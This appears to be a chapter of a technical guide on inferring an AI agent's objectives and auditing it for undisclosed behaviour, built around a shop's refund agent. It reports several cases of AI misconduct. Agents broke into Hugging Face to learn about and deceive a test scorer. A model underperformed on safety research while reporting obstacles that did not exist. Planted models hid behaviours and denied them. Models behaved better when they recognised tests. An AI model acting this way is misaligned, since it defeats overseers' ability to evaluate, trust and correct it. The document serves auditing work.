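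*Why Did My Model Do That?* describes changing one thing and rerunning the case as by far the most effective way to check a supposed motive, but notes that it can be hard to tell what the change altered. A customer who threatens to complain usually also writes a longer and angrier message, so deleting the threat may remove the anger too. A third version of each claim, equally long and angry but without the threat, would separate the effect of the threat from the effects of length and anger.

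### Why behaviour alone cannot identify a goal

Researchers have studied this problem, called inverse reinforcement learning, since long before language-model agents existed. In reinforcement learning, a reward function specifies how much reward each situation brings, and a program learns to collect as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to recover the reward function from behaviour.

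Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, showed that a large set of reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their theorem. The observed behaviour is optimal for a reward function *R* exactly when, for every available action *a*,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

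Here *R* lists the reward for arriving in each situation. P_π contains the probabilities of moving between situations if the agent behaves as observed, and P_a contains them if it takes action *a* instead. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The expression (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total reward the agent can expect from each situation onwards. The inequality therefore requires that, in every situation, the observed action leads on average to a future at least as good as any alternative would.

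Usually many reward functions meet this condition. A reward of zero everywhere always does, because every behavior then earns the same reward.

Amin and Singh divide the ambiguity into a part that is unavoidable and a part that experiments can remove. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four situations lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, so no experiment can distinguish them, and there is no need to. Experiments also cannot exclude the zero reward. But two reward functions that differ by more than shifting and rescaling may recommend the same actions in one environment and different actions in another. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can design the environments freely can remove this part of the ambiguity with a small number of experiments. If the experimenter has to choose from a fixed set of environments, picking the most informative one each time comes close to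 the best possible choice.

This result is the theoretical case for probes, and it suggests that the next probe should be the one that would exclude the most candidates. But the proof assumes that the agent always acts optimally and has the same reward function everywhere. A refund agent that sometimes misreads a date does not always act optimally.

Without that condition, an agent's actions alone don't determine its reward function, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They wrote about inferring people's preferences, but the argument applies to any agent that makes mistakes. They split the agent into a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into actions and includes all the agent's errors and biases. An observer sees only the actions. Whatever those actions are, any reward function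 can be paired with a planner that produces them, because the planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour.

For the refund agent, at least these descriptions fit everything it does:

- It wants to avoid complaints and is fairly good at it.
- It wants to cause complaints and is so bad at it that it does the opposite.
- It wants nothing, and simply acts as it does.
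- It wants, in every situation, to do exactly what it does there.

More data won't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the agent does in every situation. They argue that preferring the simplest description doesn't exclude the silly ones either. The last two descriptions need little more than a record of the behaviour, so they are among the simplest. The second is about as complex as the first, because it only reverses the signs of the goal and the planner. This part of the argument is less formal than the rest, since a description's simplicity depends on the language it is written in, and they have to restrict the claim to "reasonable" languages.

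Their conclusion is that an observer needs assumptions that do not come from the observations. As *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) notes, adding assumptions until only one reward function remains is a common response in this field. The shop's owners make several, mostly without noticing:

- The agent is roughly competent. If it can apply the policy to calm customers, they assume it could also do so for angry ones.
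- Its mistakes are more or less random. They do not consistently favour one side.
- Its objective is one that a refund agent might plausibly have, given its prompt and the way developers train language models. Nobody tests whether it wants to cause complaints.
- The objective stays the same from one probe to the next.

These assumptions are reasonable for a refund agent, and the owners can test parts of them, as they do with the calm versions of the claims. But even that test assumes that the agent is not failing on purpose. That assumption matters more when somebody may have trained the agent to hide a behaviour.

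The owners also don't have to narrow the agent's objective down to a single candidate. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that ambiguity is harmless if all the plausible reward functions lead to the same outcome in the intended use. "Avoid complaints" and "please the customer" may be impossible to tell apart in most refund cases. If the shop only wants to know whether threats make the agent give refunds, it doesn't need to determine which of the two the agent is pursuing.

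### What models choose when they have to do the work

Asking an agent about its goals is a poor substitute for probes because self-reports have predicted behaviour poorly. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which they show by choosing. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested the revealed preferences of 20 models from ten providers. In each trial, a model chose one of two tasks and then had to start on it.

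In the first experiment, models chose between a short version of a task and one exactly twice as long. Three kinds of task were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and three were creative, such as inventing metaphors. Models chose the short version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones, even when the amount of text was the same, and the difference was larger in more capable models.

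Wang, Lobanova and colleagues call this tedium aversion. If it carries over to agents, it could explain the refund agent's skipped policy checks. However, the models may have been avoiding errors instead of boredom, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. The tedious tasks, unlike the creative ones, have right answers, so a longer list of numbers to convert offers more chances to make a mistake, while an extra metaphor can hardly be wrong.

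In the second experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from Quora. The researchers also wrote some designed to elicit the kind of text that models produce when they can write whatever they like, and nearly every model preferred these to all the others. The researchers converted the choices into Elo ratings, which predict how often a model will choose one question over another. Other things being equal, questions to which an honest answer would probably be unwelcome were rated 310 points lower, which means a model would choose them only about 14% of the time.

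This result is the most relevant to the refund agent, because a refusal is an honest answer that the customer does not want. The agent can't choose its customers, but it can pass a case to a human. The owners should check whether it hands over claims it ought to refuse, which they would miss if they counted only wrong payments.

The third experiment used professional tasks that agents might do, drawn from nine sectors of the economy. Models tended to prefer technical and scientific work to real estate. They agreed less about sectors than about types of question. Correlations between their sector rankings were around 0.5 to 0.6, compared with a median of 0.79 for types of question, and some pairs of models had unrelated or slightly opposed rankings. Putting a new model in the refund agent's harness may therefore change the agent's preferences, and the owners would have to run their probes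 again.

These findings have several limitations. Some models had a strong position bias, favouring either the first or the second option regardless of content. The researchers varied the order and corrected the ratings to account for this. They also counted cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so no ranking fits its choices. More capable models had fewer cycles, but for the professional tasks this trend mostly disappeared when the researchers excluded models with a strong position bias. Language models labelled the questions and often disagreed about the labels, so an apparent preference for one feature may be a preference for another that tends to occur with it.

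The models may also have noticed that they were being tested. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues consider this less serious than usual, because few of the choices have an obviously right answer and the model has to do the task it picks. They criticise an earlier study by Gu, Wang and Han (2025) for calling choices in imaginary trolley problems "revealed" preferences. The criticism is fair, although nobody has shown that having to do a task is a burden to a language model as it is to a person.

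### Allowing the agent not to choose

The format of the question can change the result as much as the model does. Mahajan and colleagues had 24 models rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in two ways. For the stated ranking, the model said which of two values mattered more. For the revealed ranking, it chose between two actions in 3,000 written dilemmas that set values against each other. By the standard of Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, these choices are hypothetical too. Mahajan and colleagues measured how well the two rankings agreed by their rank correlation, which is 1 if they are in the same order and around 0 if they are unrelated.

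The researchers ran three versions of the comparison:

| Stated preferences | Revealed preferences | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model must choose | Model must choose | Correlations differ widely between models |
| Model may answer "equal" or "depends" | Model must choose | Correlations rise markedly; for Llama 3.1 405B from about 0.2 to about 0.7 |
| Model may answer "equal" or "depends" | Model may answer "equal" or "depends" | Correlations near zero or negative for many models |

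The models did not change between the versions. When they could give a neutral answer about their values, they did so in 48% to 100% of the comparisons. The researchers left these answers out of the ranking, and the stronger preferences that remained matched the forced choices better. When the models could also stay neutral in the dilemmas, many did so nearly every time, which left too few choices for a reliable ranking. A reader would conclude from the second version that models largely act on their values, and from the third that they don't. But the third version is better evidence that many models have no firm ranking of these values.

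Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's stated ranking into its system prompt and repeated the dilemmas. The models' choices rarely moved closer to the ranking and often moved further away, and the Claude models consistently did worse. So if the shop adds "the policy takes priority over customer satisfaction" to the prompt, it should run the probes again instead of assuming the sentence works.

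For the refund agent, the neutral answer is to pass the case to a person. Suppose it refused five of the 11 claims it did not refund and handed over the other six. If the owners excluded the handovers as undecided, the refund rate would rise from 45% (9 of 20) to 64% (9 of 14), although the agent had done nothing differently. If they removed the option to hand over, they would be testing a choice that the agent never faces in production.

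It is better to keep the option and have each objective predict all three outcomes. The owners might expect an agent that applies the policy to pay 5% of the claims, refuse 90% and hand over 5%, and an agent that avoids complaints to pay 60%, refuse 15% and hand over 25%. The ratio then becomes

(0.60 / 0.05)⁹ × (0.15 / 0.90)⁵ × (0.25 / 0.05)⁶

which is about 10 billion to 1, compared with 380,000 to 1 when refusals and handovers counted as the same thing. The handovers were evidence too.

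The two studies suggest a few other precautions. The agent should carry out its decision with its tools in the sandbox rather than describe what it would do. The owners should vary the order of whatever they present to it, for instance whether the threat comes before or after the reason for the return. They should also make the claims look real, with ordinary names and typing errors, so that the agent has less reason to treat them as a test. And if the agent puts the policy before speed, speed before avoiding complaints, and avoiding complaints before the policy, they should accept that no single ranking describes it.

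### How METR inferred a motive from records

Sometimes nobody can run a probe, and investigators have to infer the motive from records, as happened after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents were taking a cybersecurity evaluation in which each had to exploit a particular weakness in a program, and an automatic scorer decided whether it had passed. Many of the tasks were impossible. About 700 agents joined the attack, although nobody had asked them to.

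METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the agents' transcripts and concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer". OpenAI had first given a more obvious explanation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, which was that the agents wanted to steal the answers.

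METR had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tag every reason they found in the written reasoning. An agent could have several:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
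| Exploring without a definite aim | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These counts give little basis for choosing between the first two reasons, since at least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both tags. METR's analysis agent therefore also picked a main motive for each agent. The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60% of them and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30%.

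The agents' behavior before the attack is better evidence. Within hours of first contacting one another, they had found a way to produce the expected answer for any of the tasks. They didn't trust it, because they wrongly believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained in an unintended way. They then spent days on joint projects to deceive the scorer, and the attack developed from these projects. Agents that only wanted answers would have had little reason to do this, whereas agents that wanted to get past the scorer still had a problem to solve. Many were also convinced that their own task was impossible, so they had no reason to expect that there was a valid solution to steal.

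METR was fairly cautious about these findings. The investigators had no time to check the tags in detail, and they say the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart, because an agent might have wanted other agents' records to learn about the scorer. Often an agent had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to find something useful. The AI agents that did the tagging made errors elsewhere in the investigation and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents involved. Greenblatt's shorter summary of the investigation (2026) names learning about the scorer as the most common reason without repeating these reservations, so someone who reads only the summary will be too confident in that ranking.

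The investigators could not question or rerun the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it. If it had still been available, they might have told new agents in a sealed copy of the test that the scorer looks only at the answer. If the agents had then stopped once they had the answer, that would have made the case for the scorer motive much stronger. The refund agent's owners can still run such tests, as long as the supplier offers the old model.

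### Whether the agent has an objective at all

One objection is that the refund agent may have no goal to infer. A language model produces text in response to its context, so the agent's decisions may just be many separate responses to what customers write.

The agent may want nothing and simply act as it does, which is the third description that Armstrong and Mindermann's argument allows. Some evidence supports this. Many of the models that Mahajan and colleagues tested had no firm ranking of values, and some in *AI Revealed Preferences* chose in cycles or by position. But this description fits every possible behaviour, so no observation can refute it, and it can't give the owners the predictions they need for claims that the agent has not yet seen.

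The word "objective" is worth keeping if it helps us predict what an agent will do. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues use "preference" to mean only a stable disposition to choose one thing over another, and take no position on whether models experience anything. Knowing an agent's objective in this sense lets us predict two things that a list of its responses does not. The agent should behave similarly in situations that look different but have the same consequences for the goal, and it should look for another way when the usual one is blocked. The agents in the Hugging Face case looked for other ways when they tried to alter the program under attack, the records and the scoring, all to the same end. Someone who knew that end could have anticipated a fourth approach that a list of the first three would not have suggested.

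The refund agent's owners can run the same kind of test. In one set of new claims, the customer doesn't mention a complaint but says she writes a popular blog about online shops. In another, the payment tool is out of order and the agent can only offer a voucher. If the agent's objective is to avoid complaints, it should be generous to the blogger and offer vouchers to customers who threaten to complain. A conditional rule, such as "if the customer uses the word 'complaint' and the claim is below 50 euros, the agent usually pays", would give no reason to expect either behavior. The owners write down both sets of predictions, run the claims and check which set was more accurate.

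Suppose the agent refuses the blogger and offers no vouchers. The owners are then better off with the rule than with an objective, because they can see from it which claims are at risk and turn it directly into a test for the new model. For an agent with four tools and a short workflow, a dozen such rules may cover nearly everything that matters. Rules work less well for an agent that plans its own steps over several hours, because nobody can list in advance all the situations it will encounter. Even a rough idea of that agent's objective is likely to predict more of its behavior than rules would.

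## Testing for behaviour that the agent does not disclose

So far, the owners' probes test explanations the owners have already thought of. An agent may also do things nobody has thought of, and it may deny them when asked or stop doing them when it recognises a test. Searching for such behaviour takes a lot of effort because there is no list of behaviours to check and no obvious point to stop.

The search is worth doing if somebody fine-tuned the model and the owners don't know who did it or with what data, since training can add undocumented behaviour. It is also worth doing if a rare failure would do great harm, or if the traces contain actions that none of the listed objectives explains. The refund agent uses a commercial model and handles small sums, so its owners could reasonably skip this step. They would have a reason to search, though, if they found that the agent had advised 19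 customers in one month to return their goods through the same small delivery company (invented, like the rest of the example), and that company did not appear in the prompt, the policy extracts or the customers' memory records.

### What an agent may leave undisclosed

The agent might readily admit to recommending the delivery company, but nobody has had a reason to ask. People find this kind of behaviour by reading sessions without a fixed question in mind. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes a case at OpenAI in which GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Users' reactions can also help. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) uses reasoning models to detect from users' responses that something went wrong and to work out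 what it was. At the shop, a customer's reply of "Why this company?" would be a useful lead.

An agent may also deny a behaviour, or show no sign of it in its written reasoning. Self-reports are unreliable even when nobody has trained the agent to hide anything, so the owners have to compare what it does in matched cases. OpenAI gave its model GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks after researchers noticed that, during safety research, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. According to the company's account, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the model completed about 10% of the hidden grading items when the task was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as work on capabilities.

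In most of the sessions that first raised suspicion, Astra's reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag it. An OpenAI researcher says there is no evidence of a strategy, and that the model may have found the tasks dubious without wanting to refuse them. The comparison shows the difference in performance whichever explanation is right.

If an agent behaves differently in tests than in production, even a well-designed sandbox probe can produce the wrong result. The owners then have to compare its behaviour in the two settings.

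### A search with a known answer

Nobody can measure what share of a deployed agent's undisclosed behaviour a search finds, because the full set of that behaviour is unknown. Researchers therefore test search methods on models in which they have planted hidden behaviour. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and measured how often an automated investigator identified it.

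Some of the behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations, while others appear only in particular circumstances. One model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another, when given an impossible programming problem, writes a program that returns the expected test answers and presents it as a complete solution.

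The researchers trained each behaviour into Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in two ways. They trained some copies on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the others on 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which the model had supposedly shown the behaviour.

Many of the resulting models admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. An automated system extracted confessions, and another model rewrote each one so that it revealed nothing. The researchers trained half of the models on the rewritten answers alone. The other half also received the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, which made them confess less often. With 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of training against confession, there were 56 models.

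The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It was told that the model had a planted behaviour but not what the behaviour was. It could write system prompts and hold conversations, and in most set-ups it had one additional tool. After generating 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if a language model judged any of them right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and set-up.

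| What the investigator had besides conversation | How the tool works | Successful runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper model | The helper writes many openings, and the target continues them as plain text instead of answering as an assistant | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper model | The target writes what the user would say next, in many different conversations | 53.2% |
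| Prefilling with a helper model | The helper writes the first words of the target's answers, and the target has to continue from there | 51.6% |
| One of these three tools without a helper | The investigator writes its own inputs | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri | A separate auditing program holds conversations on preset themes, and the investigator can read 50 of them or their summaries | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The tool shifts the target's internal activity in a direction associated with honest answers | 22.3% |

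The three best tools take the target out of the situation where it learned not to disclose its behaviour. When the model that favours Anthropic's researchers had to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then tried users from different AI companies and noticed the favouritism. With these tools, the investigator succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with weaker training against confession, but it rarely succeeded with conversation alone.

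The tools were better than ordinary conversation only when the investigator also had the helper model. Most of the improvement came from trying many varied inputs, which the investigator tended not to do on its own.

### Why tools that read the internals helped less

Some tools read or change the numbers that a model computes while it processes text. A sparse autoencoder breaks those numbers down into features that people can label, such as "government regulation". The logit lens shows which words rank as most likely partway through the computation. An activation oracle is a second model that describes the first one's internal state in words.

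These tools can provide clues. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. In one version, the investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs through conversation and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which turned up features related to AI governance. But it found the scepticism in 15 of 16 runs by prefilling with a helper, without access to the internals.

Tools that use the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and with the weaker training against confession. They lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession. The tools' raw output was too long and noisy for the investigator to use directly, so the researchers had to filter it in several stages. Honesty steering often made models confess to misbehaviour they didn't have, and the investigator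 wasted effort following up these false confessions.

### Evidence that the investigator does not use

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce the right evidence without helping the investigator, a problem they call the tool-to-agent gap. The investigator often didn't use the tool. In two thirds of the runs where it had text completion without a helper, it never tried text completion. When it prefilled the target's replies, it often supplied words that the target would probably have written anyway.

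Tools could also distract the investigator. After reading Petri's summaries, it questioned the target about a third as often as it did without them. In half of these runs, it tested ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which it hardly ever considered otherwise. Petri did help it find models that give in to users who are wrong, a behaviour that usually takes several messages to appear.

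In other cases, the investigator saw the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. For the model that cheats on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming. The investigator then asked the model general questions about puzzles and code instead of giving it an impossible problem.

### How the training changed the result

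How the researchers trained a model mattered as much as which tool the investigator used. Across all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models that were trained on demonstrations and had the stronger training, it succeeded in 22.2% of runs, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

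The documents describe the behaviour, so a model trained on them can reproduce the description when it continues a text. Text completion with a helper succeeded on more than 80% of runs with these models. A model trained on demonstrations may never have seen a description of its behaviour. The stronger training against confession then penalises any description it does produce.

If a previous owner had fine-tuned the refund agent on the staff's old replies, it would also have learned from demonstrations, so its current owners should expect poor results, closer to 22% than to 58%. However, the previous owner would have trained it to deny things only if they had something to hide.

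### How far this applies to deployed agents

The planted behaviours came from narrow training on one theme, which can leave traces that are unusually easy to find. Behaviour that emerges gradually from a developer's ordinary training may be harder to detect. Sheshadri and colleagues report their main results for a single original model. A stronger investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5 might do better.

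The scoring favours the investigator. Nine wrong guesses did not lower its score, but at the shop each wrong guess would need its own set of probes. The investigator also had advance information that there was something to find. Every target had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often an investigator would wrongly flag a harmless model. The researchers also developed the tools on 12 of the 56 models and appear to include those models in the totals, which may make the tools look slightly better than they are.

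Access is another obstacle, because a shop that rents a commercial model can't read its internals, and the supplier may not allow prefilling or plain text completion. The shop can still have a helper model write hundreds of varied customer messages, but *AuditBench* is weak evidence that this would work. The most similar tool it tested was Petri, and the investigator did worse with Petri than without it.

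### How researchers measure recognition of tests

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, trained models to take fewer covert actions. The rate of covert actions fell, but the models also recognised tests more often, which may explain part of the improvement. A follow-up post, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), says that models' recognition of tests has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

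Researchers can look for remarks about tests in a model's reasoning or answers. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) counted such remarks in simulated research work at an AI company. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 17.1% of cases with reasoning switched on, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3%. These figures are a lower bound on how often the models recognised a test, because a model can recognise one without mentioning it.

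Another method is to show the model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts, using up to five questions chosen separately for each model. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89 (guessing gives 0.5), and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. This shows how well models can recognise a test when asked, but not whether they think about it unprompted.

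Their measurements depended heavily on which model wrote the transcript and which question was asked. All the models tended to classify transcripts written by Claude models as real use, whatever the conversation was about. Which model wrote the transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in the scores. Questions that worked well for one model could work badly for another. A team that runs this check with one question and a mixed set of transcripts may therefore get a misleading result.

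Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for signs that it recognises a test without saying so. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier could tell from the internal activity of all six models whether they were processing a test prompt. Anthropic uses a stricter measure, the share of audit transcripts in which internal signs of recognition connect to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives this share as 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. But cheema objects that Anthropic hardly explains in its report how recognition changed the choices, so readers can't tell whether the model's results look too good or too bad.

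### What recognition does to a test result

Some evidence suggests that a model behaves better when it knows somebody is testing it. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's internal signs of recognising a test, certain kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, according to the company's report, quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic notes that suspecting a test may also help the model recognise misuse, so suppressing that suspicion could weaken a safeguard that also works in real use.

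In OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in comparable situations in production. The test measured whether the agent respects warnings it comes across during a task. All six models did worse in the test than in production, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

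The models mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of production cases. Their success depended on what they thought the test was for. Those that guessed correctly succeeded in 61.3% of attempts. Those that thought they had to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material succeeded in 22.8%, presumably because they took a genuine warning for an attack. Hsu and Arnesen then told models that they were in an evaluation, and the results did not change significantly. Telling them the right or wrong purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The test and production cases were only approximately matched, but this experiment is good evidence that what a model thinks a test is for affects its behaviour.

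A newer model may be more sensitive to being told that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison comes from one task. The line also gives a clue to what the benchmark measures, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict Hsu and Arnesen.

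If the refund agent recognises a test, the result could be distorted in either direction. Faced with an angry customer, the agent may refuse a claim it would normally pay if it thinks its firmness is being tested, or pay if it thinks its politeness is being tested. A clean result from a test that the agent recognised shows the owners how it behaves in such tests, but not how it behaves with customers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment for this reason.

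### Building tests from real sessions

The most direct remedy is to build the test from real conversations. Williams and colleagues took de-identified past ChatGPT conversations, kept everything up to a user's message, and had another model generate the next answer. They then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new answers and used the rates to forecast what would happen after release.

When asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.12% of these reconstructed conversations as tests, almost the same as the 5.38% for real conversations. It correctly identified between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts from conventional tests, which were often recognizable by their format, such as exam-style questions.

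For kinds of prohibited content whose rate changed by at least half between models, the forecasts got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model. The worst GPT-5.4 forecast was for misuse of the browser as a calculator. The forecast rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the production system.

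Agents are harder to simulate because their tools respond to a changing world. Williams et al. had a language model imitate the tool results in about 120,000 coding sessions from their own colleagues. When the imitator had only basic information, another model chose the imitation over the real session 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% when the imitator could also use the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool results and read-only access to network services. If the two were indistinguishable, the expected rate would be 50%.

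Souly and colleagues rebuilt the tools and request patterns of Claude Code for their simulations. On ordinary coding tasks, the best model could tell the simulation from real use only 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. Models recognised the simulation more often when the task offered an opportunity to sabotage safety research, because the request itself was unusual, and more realistic tools would not change that. This matters less for the refund agent, since real customers do threaten to complain.

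The shop can build its probes from recorded sessions in the same way. It keeps the prompt, memory record and tool results up to the point of decision, changes one detail, such as the amount, and lets the agent continue in the sandbox. The changed detail has to be consistent with the rest of the session. If the customer's message mentions a 500-euro coat but the order search returns a 40-euro scarf, the agent has reason to suspect a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses this problem, and Infobae reports that the company warns that each generation of models notices such inconsistencies more easily. A test environment that seems realistic to the old model may not seem realistic to its replacement.

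Before changing any details, the owners should replay unaltered sessions in the sandbox and compare the results with production. In the traces, the agent skipped the policy check in about 9% of refunds. If it skips the check about as often in the replayed sessions, the sandbox is probably realistic enough for studying that step. If it skips the check in only 1%, either the sandbox differs from production in some way that matters or the agent recognises the test. The owners can't rely on the probes until they know which.

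### What finding nothing justifies

A failed search lowers the probability of hidden behaviour by an amount that depends on how good the search is. Let *q* be the probability before the search that the agent has such a behaviour, and *s* the probability that the search would find it. If the search never raises a false alarm, the probability after finding nothing is

*q*(1 − *s*) / (*q*(1 − *s*) + 1 − *q*)

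Suppose the refund agent's owners think there is a 10% chance that it has an undisclosed behaviour, and a search finds none. If the search has the best average success rate in *AuditBench*, 58.0%, the probability falls to about 4.5%. At the 22.2% rate for the hardest models, it falls only to about 8%. Repeating the search with the same tool lowers the probability less than these averages suggest, because they combine behaviours that the investigator nearly always found with others it nearly always missed, so ten searches may all miss the same behaviour.

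The owners can estimate *s* for their own search. A colleague adds a secret instruction to a copy of the agent, for example to be more generous to customers from one city and deny doing so. Someone who hasn't seen the instruction then searches for it without reading the prompt. Finding 13 of 20 such instructions would be some evidence that the search works, although instructed behaviour may be easier to find than behaviour that comes from training.

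Even a good search covers only the situations that somebody tried. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage in any of the four models they tested, but they caution that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident that nobody will catch it, or only after some other trigger. A search can also miss rare behaviour, as any sample of sessions can.

For the shop, suppose the search confirms that the agent sometimes recommends the delivery company, including in replayed sessions, and that it denies having a preference. The owners find no other undisclosed behaviour in 600 replayed sessions and 2,000 messages from a helper model. By the bound for zero events, any other behaviour that they would have noticed probably occurs in fewer than 0.5% of sessions like the 600. The bound doesn't cover the yearly tax summary, which they didn't replay, or behaviour that needs a trigger they never supplied.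 They therefore write "none found" in their entry rather than "the agent has no hidden behaviour", and add the model version, the kinds of session, the tools they used and the result for the planted instructions (13 of 20). They keep the payment check switched on whatever the search finds.

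## Writing a baseline and deciding whether to change the agent

The refund agent's owners now have traces, interview notes, probe results and a list of open questions. Before they replace the model, they need to write down their findings so that someone else can check them. They also need tests they can run on both the old and new versions.

### The record of findings

Each entry in the record makes one claim about the agent and gives the reasons for believing it. Here are three of the shop's entries (invented):

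| Claim | Evidence | Confidence | Confirmed by | What would refute it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objective: a threat to complain makes the agent pay some claims it should refuse | It paid 9 of 20 such claims in the sandbox, and 1 of 20 without the threat | Medium | Service staff, who remember similar cases | Equal rates in a larger set of new claims |
| Workflow: only VIP customers get refunds without a policy search | 60 of 660 refunds, all to VIP customers | High, for the current model | Nobody yet | One such refund to a customer without the tag |
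| Constraint: no single refund above 200 euros leaves the account without approval | No breach in 80 requests; the payment check stopped every attempt in the sandbox | High | The administrator of the payment account | One such payment in the provider's records |

Without a rule for the confidence column, people will fill it in according to how sure they feel. The shop could reserve "high" for claims that are supported by two independent sources and have passed a test that could have refuted them.

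The evidence column should also include the source of each finding. If the shop's export of VIP tags turns out to be incomplete, the owners can then find every entry that relied on it. Palanisamy and Thiagarajan checked that their description of an old system was detailed enough to build a replacement from. The shop could do a smaller version of that check by having someone who has never seen the agent read the record and predict its decisions on 20 old claims.

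An engineer can confirm that something happens, but usually can't confirm that the shop wants it. The record should state which of the two a person confirmed.

### When the prompt, people and traces disagree

Many of these disagreements disappear once the owners ask what each source is evidence of. Traces show what the agent did, and the recorded requests show what it was told to do. People and old documents are the best evidence of what the shop wanted. For example, the prompt may require a policy check and a supervisor may say the agent always makes one, while the traces contain 60 refunds without one. The supervisor is then wrong about what the agent did but may be right about what the shop wanted.

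When two records of the same event conflict, the owners should prefer the one closer to the effect. For example, if the harness noted that a payment failed but the payment provider has a record of the transfer, they should prefer the provider's record.

The person responsible for the refund policy decides whether a behaviour is a fault. At the shop, that is the head of customer service. The engineers can tell her how often the agent does something and what it costs, but they shouldn't use the model change to correct the behaviour without her approval. She can exempt regular customers from a policy check, but she can't waive a term in the shop's agreement with its insurer.

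### Characterization tests

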